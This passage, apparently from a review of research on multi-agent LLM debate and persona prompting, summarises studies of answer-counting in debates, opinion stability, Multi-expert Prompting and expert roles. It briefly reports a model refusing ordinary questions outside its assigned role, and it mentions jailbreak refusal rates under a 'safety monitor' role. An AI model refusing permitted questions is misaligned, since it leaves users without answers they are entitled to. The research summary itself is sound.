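| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the four beliefs average exactly 60%.

This result concerns the individual agent, and the final vote can still get worse. In the example, a vote over the first answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote after one exchange 64.2%, because all three agents now share the same lucky or unlucky shift. If they went on until they agreed completely, the vote would be right only as often as one agent, 60%. (For agents who are right less than half the time, the same effect slightly helps the vote.)

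### Where real debates depart from the model

The proof assumes that agents start with the same beliefs, all read one another, and count answers without regard to the reasoning behind them. The last assumption matters most, because it makes a right solution no more convincing than a wrong one. The urn model therefore excludes what happened in the treasure-chest problem, where another agent's solution led an agent to reread the question and correct itself. Arguments may still help under the theorem, but any average gain must come from agents telling good reasoning from bad, since counting answers can't produce one. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the same model, adds that the model ignores the order in which an agent reads the responses and any further thinking the agent does on its own.

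Relaxing the other two assumptions has a limited effect. Choi and colleagues consider four agents in a ring, each reading its own answer and those of its two neighbours. Each agent's urn starts with one ball for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and only one agent answers correctly. After the agents read the answers, the one opposite the correct agent has a belief of 20% in the right answer, and the other three have 40%. In the next round, the opposite agent's expected belief rises to 25% and its neighbours' falls to 37.5%, so the guarantee no longer holds for individual agents, but the group's average stays at 35%. They prove a similar result for agents with different beliefs, provided that all the agents read one another and their urns are the same size.

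A team's best member then loses as much accuracy as the others gain. If one agent is right 80% of the time and another 40%, and each has ten balls in its urn, one exchange moves them on average to 76.7% and 43.3%. If the weaker agent is easier to sway, with only five balls, it rises to 45.7%, and the pair's average goes from 60% to 61.2%. Debate can therefore raise average accuracy, even when agents only count answers, if the agents who know more also hold their beliefs more firmly.

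Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by measuring the average accuracy of five debating agents after each round. They describe the results as essentially flat, and many are. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, scored 80.2% on professional medicine after both the first round and the fifth. But its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic and from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K. The series also seems to begin after the agents have read one another's answers once. Single answers from the same model scored 87.1% on GSM8K and 81.4% on arithmetic, where the debaters averaged 54.0% after round one. If these figures are comparable, the largest change was a drop in accuracy during the first exchange, before the series begins.

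### Reported agreement and actual choices

The counting model also implies that agents move towards the views of those who disagree with them. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found very little such movement among newer models discussing matters of opinion. The study used 50 multiple-choice questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection drawn from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Two or three agents first answered separately, each choosing an option and writing a paragraph of reasons, and then replied to one another for four or five turns. With every reply, an agent also reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering and restated its choice. The other agents saw only the reply.

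Some committees consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some of different GPT-5.6 models, and some of models from different developers (Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling). Qian also made each turn friendly, hostile or neutral in tone. Friendly turns included an instruction to seek common ground, and hostile turns included one to stress-test each position and agree only for a substantive reason. Neutral turns had no added instruction.

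Tone had a large effect on reported agreement. Depending on the committee, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Under hostile instructions, copies of Terra mostly reported qualified agreement, while mixed pairs reported qualified disagreement in 43.7% of replies. Agents reported strong disagreement in 9 of 7,797 replies. A separate model that judged only the text of the replies gave the same rating as the agents in 81.8% to 92.2% of cases, so the agents' ratings broadly describe what they wrote.

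The debaters rarely changed their choices. An agent's last stated choice matched its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. Most switches came with explicit concessions. In the sampled turns where an agent reported strong agreement after a partner had pushed back, it switched every time in committees of one model (16 turns) or one family (19 turns), and 55% of the time in mixed pairs (20 turns). Agents that kept disagreeing switched at most 3.1% of the time.

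Qian also privately instructed one agent in a mixed pair to oppose the message it was answering. Its partner then reported qualified disagreement in 76.0% of replies, compared with 25.7% in the ordinary debates, but changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4%.

Token probabilities suggest a reason for this stability. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it went on to hold a probability of 45.9% when its prompt contained only the question, and 93.0% when the prompt also contained its own stated answer. Later pushback barely changed this probability, though it did lower Qwen's endorsement of its earlier paragraph, typically from "completely agree" to "mostly agree". In terms of the urn, an agent's own first answer seems to count for many balls and a partner's for very few.

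The study's questions have no right answers, so it doesn't measure answer quality, and keeping an opinion is neither a success nor a failure. Much of the stability may also come from agents agreeing from the start, since they reported strong agreement in 64.7% to 92.4% of replies even without a tone instruction. Qian suspects that debate would change opinions more if the agents had different information or tools, because an agent in one of the debates switched after its partner raised a consideration missing from its own reasoning. That seems plausible, but the study did not test it.

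### Right answers lost in debate

On exam questions, smaller models change their answers much more readily, often for the worse. As described above, Bertalanič and Fortuna's Ministral agents gave up many right answers after reading the others' responses. In *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), scores after each exchange among four agents show similar net losses in some cases and a gain in another.

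| Model and questions | Vote over first answers | After one exchange | After two exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, professional medicine | 70.0% | 66.5% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 74.9% | 60.0% | 50.2% |
| Falcon3 7B, formal logic | 49.4% | 51.6% | 57.7% |

Debate can make a team less accurate than a single model answering alone. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, five copies of Qwen2.5 7B scored 84.7% on GSM8K after five rounds of debate, while one copy alone scored 90.8%. They cite *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, among the studies in which debate did worse than a majority vote, especially over several rounds. Qian cites the same paper on agents that stop expressing disagreement, and a 2026 study by Pappu and colleagues on teams that do worse than their expert member. The urn model produces this last result without flattery or timidity,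 because an expert who counts everyone's answers equally drifts towards the group.

Some of the apparent changes may come from how answers are formatted. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers with the rules from earlier debate work, Qwen2.5 7B scored 66.2% on GSM8K with one answer, 67.0% with a vote and 75.3% with debate. After they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the scores were 87.1%, 94.0% and 88.7%. The older rules had marked many right answers wrong, and debate appeared to win partly because its answers were easier to extract. Scores in other debate experiments could be too high or too low for the same reason.

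Choi and colleagues tested what debate could achieve if no agent abandoned a right answer by freezing each agent's response as soon as it was correct. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. No real system can do this, because it requires knowing the answers. The test also overstates how much accuracy is lost when agents abandon right answers, since an agent that guesses repeatedly and stops when it happens to be right will become more accurate even if it learns nothing from the others.

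### Passing on the messages that disagree

Choi and colleagues also tried two rules that need no answer key. In one, an agent keeps its response if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, it adopts the majority answer with 30% probability. With two rounds of revision, each rule raised Qwen's average by about three points, to 76.3%. That is still slightly below the 76.9% from a vote over the first answers, which takes less computation. Both rules make debate behave more like a vote, so it isn't surprising that they score close to it but no higher.

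Nguyen and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach and tried to protect minority answers. Before each exchange, another model call picks the agents whose responses differ most from one another and from the majority. The script passes on those responses unchanged, along with the majority answer and a score for how uncertain the model was about each response. In one of their examples, two agents work out 27 + 6 × 15 + 7 − 0 ÷ 22 as 117 because they leave out the 7, and a third gets the correct 124. The agents settle on 117 in an ordinary debate and on 124 in the filtered one.

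The paper compares four debating agents with a vote over four first answers, and reports the better of two debate rounds. Debate therefore uses at least twice as many answers as the vote, since even one exchange doubles the number. The last two columns give a fairer comparison, using the paper's results for eight agents. All figures are averages over six datasets.

| Model | Vote, 4 answers | Filtered debate, better round | Filtered debate, one exchange (8 answers) | Vote, 8 answers |
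|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.9% | 55.9% | 54.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.4% | 64.0% | 63.9% | 65.2% |
| Falcon3 7B | 73.3% | 74.4% | 72.6% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 71.1% | 70.9% | 71.9% |

With eight answers each, plain voting had a higher average score than filtered debate for all four models, even without counting the extra compute debate used for filtering calls and longer prompts. The six-point lead for the smallest model in the published comparison is also doubtful, because its four-answer vote scores 49.4% on GSM8K in one table and 60.4% in another, although the two scores should match. Filtered debate did better on some datasets, such as formal logic, where Falcon3 scored 58.2% with one filtered exchange and 52.8% with the eight-answer vote.

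Filtering the responses that agents read clearly improves on ordinary debate, but disagreement may not be the main reason. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5 3B, a filter instructed to keep the most different responses raised accuracy from 46.3% to 79.7%, and one instructed to keep the most similar responses raised it to 73.0%. The gap between the two filters is about the size of the variation between runs, so most of the benefit seems to come from other parts of the method, perhaps from giving agents less to read or showing them the majority answer.

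### Diverse first answers and calibrated confidence

Zhu and colleagues changed both the answers that start a debate and the weight that agents give them. To choose the starting answers, they sampled ten candidates and selected five with as many distinct final answers as possible. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 had not produced more variety, and Qwen sometimes repeated the same answer in Chinese or Korean.

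The selection raises coverage but discards information about how common each answer was. If seven of ten candidates give the right answer and three give different wrong ones, the debate may start with only two right answers out of five. This could explain why debates from diverse answers scored below a plain vote on the full MMLU set with both models tested. The reported coverage gain is also hard to reconcile with the small rise in distinct answers. For Qwen, coverage rose from 79.2% to 91.0%, while the average number of distinct answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61. About three in four of the added answers would have to be correct, which is surprisingly high for answers that five ordinary samples had missed.

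The second change addresses the martingale. Zhu and colleagues trained the model to attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer, rewarding it when high scores went with right answers and low scores with wrong ones. They then trained it to consider the other agents' scores when revising its answer. In the urn model, an answer with a high score adds more to the urn than one with a low score. If right answers in the three-agent example carry an average weight of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.4, an agent's expected belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 63.8% in one round. If confidence didn't track correctness, there would be no such expected rise.

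During training, the agents learned to ignore each other's reasoning and print only a final answer, so Zhu and colleagues added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". An agent that uses these phrases refers to the others but may not have weighed their arguments.

| Average over six benchmarks | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Vote over five answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
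| Ordinary debate, five rounds | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from diverse answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Confidence accounts for more of the improvement than diversity does. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version to combine answers without any reward for confidence, starting from the same diverse answers. It averaged 74.0% with Qwen and 70.0% with Llama, so the confidence scores added about two points with Qwen and one with Llama. The combined method also beat the vote on the two benchmarks outside its training data, which makes it less likely that the improvement was limited to the benchmarks used in training.

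The combined method leads voting by about two points, but the budgets are again unequal. The combined method generates 30 answers per question (ten candidates, then four rounds of five revisions) and needs extra training, while the vote uses five answers from the untrained model. Two missing comparisons would be more informative: a vote over 30 answers, and a vote that weights each answer by the trained model's confidence. If the weighted vote did as well, the gain would come from the confidence scores, and the agents would not need to read one another's answers.

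## One model playing several experts: Multi-expert Prompting

Most of the agents in those debates had identical instructions and differed only through random sampling. *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (Long, Yen and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each agent a different profession. The agents answer without seeing one another's responses, and another model call merges the answers into one text. Any gain over ordinary sampling must therefore come from the professions or the merge, and the paper includes controls that help separate the two.

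Multi-expert Prompting extends *ExpertPrompting* (2023), in which a model first describes the expert best suited to a question and then answers as that expert. Long and colleagues object that a single expert gives one-sided answers to questions that have several defensible answers. Their main example is the question "Is it ethical to eat meat?" With ExpertPrompting, ChatGPT answered as an ethicist specialising in animal rights and the environment, and called eating meat unethical.

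### Three answers and one merge

Multi-expert Prompting first asks the model to name three diverse experts and describe each in one sentence. For the question about eating meat, ChatGPT chose a nutritionist, an ethicist and an environmentalist. It then answered as each expert in a separate call. As the nutritionist, it called meat a source of protein, iron and vitamin B12 and left the choice to the individual. As the ethicist, it called eating meat unethical because of the harm to animals. As the environmentalist, it wrote that the answer depends on how farmers produce the meat.

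A fifth call reads all three answers and works through seven subtasks in a single response.

| Subtask | Result for the meat question |
|---|---|
| 1. List viewpoints that more than half of the experts share | The issue is complex and involves health, animal welfare and the environment |
| 2. List the conflicts and who holds each view | A personal choice (nutritionist) or unethical (ethicist) |
| 3. Resolve the conflicts, using the shared viewpoints and the model's own knowledge | No general verdict of "ethical" or "unethical" is possible |
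| 4. List viewpoints that only one expert raised | Sustainable farming can change the assessment (environmentalist) |
| 5. Collect the results of subtasks 1, 3 and 4 | The three points above |
| 6. Write a combined answer | Some experts object to meat, others point to health benefits, and the question is personal and complex |
| 7. Choose the best of the combined answer and the three originals | The combined answer |

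Long and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Nominal Group Technique, which Van de Ven and Delbecq described in 1974 for human meetings. Members write down ideas alone, then read them out in turn while someone records them. They discuss the list to make sure everyone understands it, then vote. Multi-expert Prompting keeps the separate writing but drops the discussion and the vote. Instead, the model determines which viewpoints most experts share during the merging call. *MDTeamGPT* (2025) traces another method, LLM Discussion, to the same technique. Its agents talk to one another in opening, discussion and convergence phases.

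The merge is more permissive than a majority vote, because a claim from one expert can enter the final answer as long as no other expert contradicts it. When the question was what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, only one of three experts explained that the sound comes from gas bubbles, and subtask 4 kept the explanation. An invented detail could get through in the same way, because the other experts may not address it.

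Errors that several experts share are even harder to remove, because subtask 1 counts a viewpoint as reliable when two of the three experts share it. Another of the paper's examples is the trick question "Are there cats that aren't cats?" Read literally, the answer is no, but the zoologist and the veterinarian both answered yes. The zoologist cited catfish and civet cats, and the veterinarian cited wildcats and hybrid breeds.

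Three undergraduates rated samples of the models' work from 1 to 3. They gave the merge an average of about 2.8 for both models. The choice of experts averaged 2.5 for ChatGPT and 2.8 for Mistral. The models could evidently follow the procedure, but these ratings don't measure whether the final answers were true.

### Different experts against repeated samples

Long and colleagues tested two older models: a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which the paper calls "ChatGPT", and Mistral 7B. Their most prominent results come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of answers that a fine-tuned ChatGPT judge labelled true. Another benchmark, FactualityPrompt, measures how often a model mentions names that the reference material doesn't support, after a factual prompt and after a non-factual one.

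| Method | TruthfulQA, ChatGPT | TruthfulQA, Mistral | FactualityPrompt errors, ChatGPT | FactualityPrompt errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 68.05% | 76.00% | 6.99 / 12.90 | 8.98 / 16.07 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 70.38% | 78.70% | 6.93 / 13.75 | 9.28 / 14.87 |
| Self-refinement | 75.89% | 81.88% | 7.11 / 13.96 | 10.36 / 14.95 |
| Several answers, model picks the most consistent | 77.11% | 81.64% | 5.51 / 9.71 | 9.98 / 15.21 |
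| Debate between two opposed agents | 64.87% | 80.78% | 5.64 / 13.06 | 17.57 / 18.27 |
| One expert (ExpertPrompting) | 80.66% | 80.34% | 5.64 / 15.66 | 11.43 / 15.32 |
| Merge of three samples, one temperature | 78.38% | 80.19% | 6.46 / 10.14 | 9.31 / 15.44 |
| Merge of three samples, three temperatures | 72.21% | 81.68% | 5.46 / 12.15 | 8.23 / 14.72 |
| Merge of three answers from one expert | 80.54% | 79.32% | 6.46 / 16.62 | 8.42 / 18.38 |
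| Multi-expert Prompting | 89.35% | 87.15% | 4.54 / 9.45 | 8.16 / 14.70 |

Multi-expert Prompting leads debate by 24 points with ChatGPT but by only six with Mistral. The 24-point lead is little evidence about debate in general, because the version of debate tested sets two agents against each other, much like the Multi-Persona method, whose accuracy depends heavily on its prompt.

The most important rows are those for the three merges without distinct experts. These merges use the same seven subtasks, so their results show how well merging works alone. On TruthfulQA, Multi-expert Prompting beat the best of them by 8.8 points with ChatGPT (72 questions) and 5.5 with Mistral (45 questions), differences too large to attribute to chance.

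In the row with one repeated expert, merging three answers did no better than a single answer. ChatGPT scored 80.54% with the merge and 80.66% without it, and Mistral's score fell by a point. The expert role and the merge, alone or together, didn't take either model much above 80% unless the experts were different. Of all the results so far, this is the clearest sign that different framings can add something that repeated sampling doesn't.

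The methods also make similar numbers of calls. Multi-expert Prompting and the merge with one repeated expert each make five, and the merges of plain samples make four. Multi-expert Prompting takes much more computation than a plain answer, though. In the meat example, the three expert answers total about 215 words and the merging response is about 350 words, for a final answer of about 80. Plain ChatGPT answered in 13 words.

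Two details weaken the controls. First, the repeated expert had a paragraph-long description, as in ExpertPrompting, while the three different experts had one sentence each. A better control would use one of those three experts three times. Second, with ChatGPT, the two merges of persona-free samples differ by six points. If the choice of temperatures matters that much, better temperatures might have narrowed the gap between these merges and the experts.

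### Whether the answers were truer

On FactualityPrompt, distinct experts barely improved on samples at three temperatures when the model was Mistral, with error rates of 8.16 and 14.70 against 8.23 and 14.72. With ChatGPT the experts still led, but on non-factual prompts the method that picks the most consistent answer came close, at 9.71 against the experts' 9.45. The methods differ even less on the paper's two safety tests. Mistral produced no toxic text under any method, and ChatGPT produced none under two of the baselines.

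The judge may account for part of the difference between the two tests. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) explains that researchers usually score TruthfulQA's written answers with two trained classifiers, one for truth and one for informativeness, and that neither label is the same as accuracy. Long and colleagues reported only the truth score for TruthfulQA. An answer that reports a range of opinions is hard to mark as false. For example, "Some experts consider it unethical, others point to health benefits" is true of eating meat whatever the right view is. Merging answers from three professions also leaves more disagreement to report than merging three samples from one prompt, so a judge that tends to mark such answers as true would favour Multi-expert Prompting over its controls. No one seems to have checked these answers for this effect.

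*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) gives reasons to take this possibility seriously. The study tested contrastive decoding, which adjusts a model's word choices by subtracting a weaker model's predictions. When Sun strengthened the adjustment, the share of truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative ones fell from 76% to 42%. Scores also depended on the judging model and its prompt. The same answers to 100 TruthfulQA questions scored 59%, 83% or 70%, and another method went from one point ahead of ordinary answers to 21 points behind. A nine-point lead under one judge is too large to be explained by sampling error, but it could still result from the choice of judge.

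Long and colleagues tested informativeness separately, on 528 open-ended questions. In pairwise comparisons, ChatGPT judged the Multi-expert Prompting answer more informative in 75% of cases and more useful in 76.5%. A human annotator agreed with 93% of the verdicts checked, so the merged answers were probably not empty. But the comparison leaves out the three merges without distinct experts, and Sun notes that model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a merge of any three answers might have won as often.

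The meat example also supports the method less than the paper suggests. Without a persona, ChatGPT gave a brief but already balanced answer, that the ethics vary with individual beliefs and cultural practices. Casting the model as an ethicist made the answer one-sided, and adding two more experts and merging the answers then largely undid this. Someone who wants a balanced overview might do just as well by asking the plain model for more detail, which would take one call.

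No published study appears to have retested Multi-expert Prompting on models from 2025 or 2026. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (2024) found that its predecessor, ExpertPrompting, produced an average gain of only 1% on reasoning benchmarks (p = 0.21). *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas don't reliably improve accuracy. Both results concern single experts, so neither rules out a benefit from combining several.

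*Zero-Shot Keyphrase Generation* (2025) ran a similar control on somewhat newer models, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, using the task of listing a document's key phrases. One specialist prompt asked for phrases that occur in the text and another for phrases that don't. Pooling the outputs of these two prompts did not beat pooling two runs of the ordinary prompt. This is only indirect evidence about Multi-expert Prompting, because the specialist prompts assigned narrower tasks rather than professions.

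### Several personas in one response

*Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) describes Solo Performance Prompting, which puts the whole discussion into a single response. The prompt contains a general instruction and two worked examples. The model lists useful participants, writes each one's ideas, drafts an answer as "AI Assistant", adds criticism from the other participants and revises. Because the personas share one run and are not separate agents, each can see everything that came before, and their errors have little chance to be independent.

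| Task, with GPT-4 | Plain prompt | Step by step | Solo Performance Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story containing the answers to 5 trivia questions | 74.6% | 67.1% | 79.9% |
| Story containing the answers to 10 trivia questions | 77.0% | 68.5% | 84.7% |
| Codenames, a word-association game | 75.4% | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Logic grid puzzles | 57.7% | 65.8% | 68.3% |

The gain on the ten-question stories is the most convincing, because it is measured on a thousand trivia answers and a script scores them by searching for each answer in the text. On the 200 logic puzzles, Multi-expert Prompting solves only five more than step-by-step reasoning does.

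Even the trivia gain may not need personas. In one case, a "Jay Chou Fan" persona recalled the last song on that singer's second album before the model began its story, so the model could copy the answer later. The step-by-step prompt made the model plan the story instead, which is less helpful. Telling the model to answer all ten questions before writing the story would have tested whether the persona helped.

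A version with two fixed personas, "AI Assistant" and "Expert", scored lower on every task than one where GPT-4 chose the personas. However, the fixed version sometimes stopped before giving a final answer, which would lower its score regardless of what the personas knew. Adding a detailed profile to each persona brought no improvement. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B did not benefit from the method, and Llama often stopped after listing the participants. Wang, Mao and colleagues leave open how much a persona improves a model's knowledge of a subject.

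### Debate-like reasoning without a persona prompt

Newer reasoning models produce something like this discussion unprompted. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with that of related models without reasoning training, on 8,262 problems. A judge model counted four behaviours: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting views against each other, and reconciling them. After adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to include questions and answers, and 21.3 points more likely to include a shift in perspective.

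The judge also divided the reasoning into distinct voices, five in one chemistry solution, and assigned each a personality and a field of expertise. Kim and colleagues validated this procedure on transcripts of human debates, where the judge attributed 82% of the words to the right person with two speakers and 69% with four. But a human debate has a known number of speakers, so this result doesn't establish that a model's reasoning contains separate voices rather than one voice that changes position.

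These comparisons are correlational, so Kim and colleagues also intervened inside a smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that tend to respond to recognisable kinds of text. One feature responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 such problems from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

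This shows causation, but for a narrower claim than the title makes. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy and produced more questions and shifts of perspective. It also produced nearly six more explicit checks per solution, and checking is especially useful in a puzzle where the model knows the target. Kim and colleagues estimate statistically that most of the gain did not come from checking and similar habits, but that estimate depends on the judge having counted those habits well. Strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy by about four points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the 28-point gain seems specific to the feature they selected rather than typical of conversational features.

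Training experiments on two models with three billion parameters provide separate causal evidence. Kim and colleagues first trained copies of each model on correct solutions to the same problems, written either as dialogues between personas or as monologues, and then rewarded the models mainly for right answers. After 40 steps of the second stage, Qwen reached about 38% accuracy with dialogues and 28% with monologues. After 150 steps, Llama reached 40% with dialogues and 18% with monologues. Training on dialogues first clearly helped, though a Qwen model that skipped the first stage eventually caught up. The dialogues may also have contained more objections and corrections than the monologues, and no experiment tested these without the personas.

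When Qwen was rewarded only for accuracy and format, its reasoning also came to include more questions and conflicts, but reconciliation hardly increased. The model seems to have learned to try competing approaches until one worked, which suits a puzzle with a checkable answer but has little in common with merging three experts' opinions. If current reasoning models already try competing approaches within one response, an outside panel of personas may add less than it did with ChatGPT in 2023. Kim and colleagues did not compare such reasoning with an outside panel.

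## What a persona costs: single roles, and persona teams in 23 small models

Multi-expert Prompting worked better with three different professions than with one profession repeated. But a role can make the agent that plays it less accurate. Several studies have measured this loss of accuracy for one role on one model. A 2026 study of 23 small models measured it for whole teams, with a vote over plain answers as the control.

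### One role on one model

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all suggest in their guides that users give a model a role, such as an expert tax analyst. Basil and colleagues tested whether this makes answers more accurate. They gave six models from OpenAI and Google two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. One was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with a doctorate in the field score 65%. The other was a set of 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

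Some prompts cast the model as a world-class expert in a field such as physics, law or history. Others gave it the role of someone with little knowledge: a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. The baseline prompt added no role.

On GPQA, no expert role reliably improved any model. The only significant gain came from the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash by 9.8 points, and Basil and colleagues treat this as a quirk of that model. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles gave no significant gain in five of the six models, and nine comparisons showed a significant loss. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved under all five expert roles, by 8.9 points with the engineer role. The three low-knowledge roles often lowered accuracy, and on GPQA o4-mini did worse under all of them. Matching the expert role to the question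 did not help either, so the physicist role did no better on physics questions than the model with no role.

Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer when its role came from the wrong field, on average in 10.56 of 25 trials, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. A refusal is a failure for a single agent, but a team's merge rule can skip it, so the team has one fewer vote rather than a wrong one.

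The study rules out a large general benefit more firmly than a small one. The 95% interval for the engineer's gain runs from 3.3 to 14.8 points, and a study with margins that wide would miss most true gains of two or three points. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on far more questions, 21,575 across 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the type of expert, expert roles left accuracy unchanged or raised it on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 70B benefited most, improving on 37% of the tasks and getting worse on none when its role named the subfield of each question, such as ancient history. With very narrow roles, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of the tasks and better on 11%.

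Expert roles therefore seem to help some models on some tasks, although neither study offers a dependable way to predict which. Irrelevant details can also do harm. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models a name or a favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. Their measure takes the worst result among twelve names or six colours, which exaggerates the typical effect. But every task had at least 200 questions, so chance can't explain a drop that large.

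### Large effects on single questions

The average effects in the Wharton study are small, but the effects on individual questions are large and go in both directions. An earlier paper from the same group, *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern with polite and commanding prompts. GPT-4o answered each GPQA question 100 times after "Please answer the following question" and 100 times after "I order you to answer the following question". The polite wording was 61 points more accurate on one question and 63 points less accurate on another. Over all 198 questions, the difference was not significant. With 100 answers per wording, chance alone would rarely produce a gap much above 20 points, even on the most extreme of 198 questions.

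Pooling could still help, because a persona with no effect on average may fail on different questions from the plain prompt, and combining their answers can then correct some of the errors.

Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, counted how often this happens on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. For each problem, a model wrote a suitable persona and then solved the problem with and without it.

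| | Right with the persona | Wrong with the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 37.4% | 13.8% |
| Wrong without it | 15.8% | 33.1% |

The persona raised the score only from 51.2% to 53.1%, but at least one of the two prompts gave the right answer on 66.9% of the problems. A judge that always picked the right answer when there was one would therefore score nearly 14 points above the better prompt. Some of that gain would be possible without a persona, since two samples from one prompt also disagree at times. The correlation between the two prompts' errors is about 0.41, roughly what Kohli found among nine different models.

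A vote between two answers can't settle a disagreement, because it always ties. Kim and colleagues therefore had a judge model compare the two solutions in both orders and repeat the comparison until the verdicts matched. After five attempts without a match, the system gave no answer. With GPT-4 on AQuA, this method scored 76.9% using 3.8 model calls on average, compared with 70.9% for a vote over four plain answers and 73.2% for a vote over six persona answers. With GPT-3.5 the lead was smaller. The judge method scored 68.0%, and the plain and persona votes scored 66.1% and 66.5%. These comparisons don't show whether the gain comes from the persona or from the judge, because none of them has a judge choosing between two plain answers.

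Another result in the paper suggests why older studies sometimes reported very large gains from personas. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, GPT-4 scored 19.8% without a persona and 92.8% with one. Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, scored 86.4% without a persona, so GPT-4 must have been able to do the task. The persona probably just led it to write out its working.

### Better style and safety, lower test scores

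A role can be useful for reasons other than accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested twelve roles on six open models, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters. Each role came in three lengths, from a bare "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens. Roles helped on some kinds of task and hurt on others, and longer descriptions strengthened most of these effects.

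On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest roles and 66.3% with the longest. A script recorded each model's answer as the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model gave the highest probability after seeing five worked examples. This measures a model's immediate guess, so the result may not carry over to agents that reason before they answer.

One extreme score suggests that the roles disturbed how models chose a letter as well as what they could recall. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on social science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, when given the general role of a "highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant" rather than a specialist. With the same text, the model lost just six points on a mixed group of other subjects.

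The safety results are more favourable. Jailbreak prompts try to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, and a "safety monitor" role raised the share of them that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. The scores count only refusals of harmful requests, so they don't show whether the role also made the model refuse harmless ones. Two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning refused almost nothing with or without a role.

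The evidence on style is mixed. A judge model scored answers to 80 two-part tasks on a scale from 1 to 10. Long expert roles raised the score by 0.65 for extracting information and by 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered it by 0.65 for coding. Each category had only ten tasks, and category scores often had an uncertainty of around 0.4. With Mistral 7B, the matching expert role lowered the overall average from 8.74 to 7.16. Hu and colleagues trained an add-on called PRISM, which switches on persona-like behaviour only for requests where it seems to help. On Qwen2.5 7B, PRISM matched the plain model's MMLU accuracy and raised the style score from 7.56 to 7.76.

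For written advice, a role may change an answer's character more than its overall quality. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. When the system picked a specialist role for each question, expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. The six-quality average barely changed, from 4.39 to 4.38. Roles did slightly better on requests for advice, especially about medicine and psychology, and worse on requests to explain a concept.

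### From a described character to a decision

A persona can also change how an agent writes without making its decisions fit the description. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, tested this with PERIL, a war game similar to Risk. The fifty personas included a geopolitical strategist, a retired intelligence officer, a genealogist and a child laughing at a street performer. They played one another in tournaments of 1,225 two-player games.

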